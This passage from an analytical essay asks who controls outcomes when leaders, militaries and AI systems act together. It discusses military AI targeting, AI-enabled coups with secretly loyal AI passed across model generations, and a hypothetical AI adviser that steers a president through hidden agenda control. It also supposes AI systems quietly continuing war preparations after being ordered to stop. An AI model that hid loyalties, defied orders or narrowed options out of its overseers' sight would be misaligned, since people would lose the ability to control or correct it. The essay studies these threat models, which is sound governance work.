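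Replacing parts of the operation could tell us more. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the Pentagon planned to replace Anthropic's models in its classified work. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* adds that, according to a government legal brief, Maven also uses the model Grok. If Maven recommends the same sorts of sites with the same sorts of errors after the change, Claude did not make the difference. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found that civilian harm rose after an earlier change, the introduction of AI to US targeting in Somalia. But other parts of that campaign may have changed at the same time, so this doesn't show that AI caused the increase.

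The US military may well be a group agent, and it may have been one before it used AI. The evidence so far suggests that it made a terrible mistake with an instrument it trusted too much, not that its staff and Maven formed a further agent with control of its own. Evidence that they kept pursuing a goal nobody had given them would change this verdict. Feldstein says these systems mainly serve to generate as many high-value targets as possible and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. In July, according to sources cited by Axios, the head of Central Command said the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Suppose commanders had then ordered fewer strikes, but staff and software had kept the number up by loosening the criteria for targets. A high number of strikes would then look like a goal of the operation itself.

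### A leader whose AI systems are loyal

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A head of state who replaced them with AI systems loyal to one person would no longer need their support.

The loyalty might also be secret. The head of an AI company could have its AI workforce build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, and each generation would pass it on to the next until secretly loyal systems were running military robots. A few executives or officials might also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons or plan strategy. Davidson and colleagues had in mind systems much more capable than those of early 2025.

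Such a leader and the AI systems could be extremely well integrated, with the systems sharing every piece of information, noticing every contradiction in the leader's plans and finding an alternative whenever a plan failed. But if the leader's aims change, everything the systems do changes too, whereas replacing the systems with equally loyal ones makes no difference. The leader is therefore in control, and the systems are instruments, however much agency they have. If the systems are secretly loyal to another human, the apparent head of state may have no control, but that other human does.

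The verdict would be different if the leader couldn't abandon the original aim. If the leader ordered an end to preparations for war and the systems quietly continued them, the systems would not really be loyal. We would then have to find out whether they were pursuing their own goal or one that the leader had helped to shape.

### A leader whose aims keep changing

Suppose the president of a small country takes office intending to end its dependence on imported gas. An AI adviser summarizes the news for her and offers three options each week. It learns which briefings she reads to the end, and she learns which questions get useful answers. She asks about costs, so it sends her more about costs, and she begins to see energy mainly as a question of cost. Two years later she signs a thirty-year contract to import gas. On her first day, she would have refused the contract and the adviser would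 not have recommended it.

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, an essay on how people might hand power to AI, provides some vocabulary for this. People make a *trust handoff* when they rely on AI systems that could seriously harm them if they chose to, as when someone uses AI-written code and could not find a flaw hidden in it. They make a *decision handoff* when AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if a human formally approves them. In the essay's analogy, a child king's word is law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the grand vizier's thinking.

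The president is not a child king, because she asks questions and rejects options. A reader of the essay suggests the term "epistemic handoff" for a president who makes every decision but relies on an AI system's briefings, and notes that this can be a hidden decision handoff. Moon and Boudreaux call this form of influence agenda control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux warns that this influence would be practically invisible, because people wouldn't know about the options an AI system had left out.

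Under the essay's test for who is in charge, the president and the adviser may have been in control as a group, because no one could have predicted the gas contract by studying only the president's mind or only the adviser's. But this isn't enough to establish group control. Their separate aims might together fully explain the contract, or it might have resulted from a gradual drift that neither of them directed.

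Replacing the president or the adviser would help show who controls the policy. If a different adviser soon led the president back to her original aim, the first adviser was probably keeping the new policy in place. If her successor kept the adviser and came round to the same policy within months, the adviser might be in control, or gas might be the better choice. The case that the government as a whole is in control would be much stronger if the policy survived either replacement, changed when someone altered the government's recorded aims, and changed for good reasons when the price of gas doubled.

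A simpler precaution is to write down ideas before consulting a model. Boudreaux does this because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. If the president did the same before each briefing, her notes would show when her aims changed and what she had just read, but not whether the change was an improvement, since good advisers also change people's minds.

### Between human takeover and AI takeover

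Forethought leans towards thinking that human takeover would be worse than AI takeover. Developers train AI systems to be kind and honest, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness in humans, and people willing to seize power are probably crueller than average. On the other hand, an AI takeover would suggest that developers had failed to align the AI, and its values might be stranger than any human's.

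If a person and an AI system controlled a country together, perhaps neither estimate would apply. A vengeful ruler could become more dangerous if a competent adviser prevented mistakes that would have ended the ruler's career, or less dangerous if the adviser talked the ruler out of revenge. To predict which, we would need to know what each wanted at the start and how each would change the other.

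A third category would also draw attention to different safeguards. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, buying military AI from several providers, and preventing any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. These measures make sense against a disloyal system or a power-hungry leader. But the gas president's adviser might pass every audit, because it is honest and does what she asks. She would benefit more from a second source of briefings and from ministers who discussed the options before the adviser narrowed them down.

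Moon and Boudreaux's model allows for such a category. It identifies an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux describes this state as one in which AI systems are in control, but the definition would also fit a lone dictator, or a president and an AI system who must agree on everything. In the last case, neither could decide alone, but the two might share no goal and only be able to block each other.

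The third category should not include every loss of human influence, because a pair controls a country only if it can keep the country on the course the pair chooses. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, people could lose influence over economies, cultures and states without any sudden takeover. Perhaps nobody would control the result.

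One critic of the essay similarly complains that the concept of handoff is vague. The critic points out that employees could destroy their company if they all decided to, yet nobody would say that the shareholders had handed trust to them. Without a clear threshold, people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a handoff has happened. "Control by the whole" could cause the same confusion unless those who use the term say which changes they expect the whole to resist.

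A more serious objection is that the category hides who benefits from the arrangement and who could still stop it. If the president's friends own the gas company, she would find it convenient to say that she and the adviser had reached the decision together and that neither was really in control. Before describing the pair as a single controller, we should find out who gained from the contract and who could have cancelled it. Neither answer is enough on its own, because a child king may enjoy the palace while the vizier rules, and a president with the legal power to dismiss her adviser may no longer have staff who can do its work. Boudreaux lists this loss of skills among the reasons people might be unable to take back control, along with the cost of removing AI systems from many institutions at once.

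The power to stop may also lie with someone outside the pair. If parliament could have ended the briefings but didn't know how much the president relied on them, the third category may correctly describe how she and the adviser chose the contract. Parliament would still have good reason to ask who had hidden the extent of her reliance.
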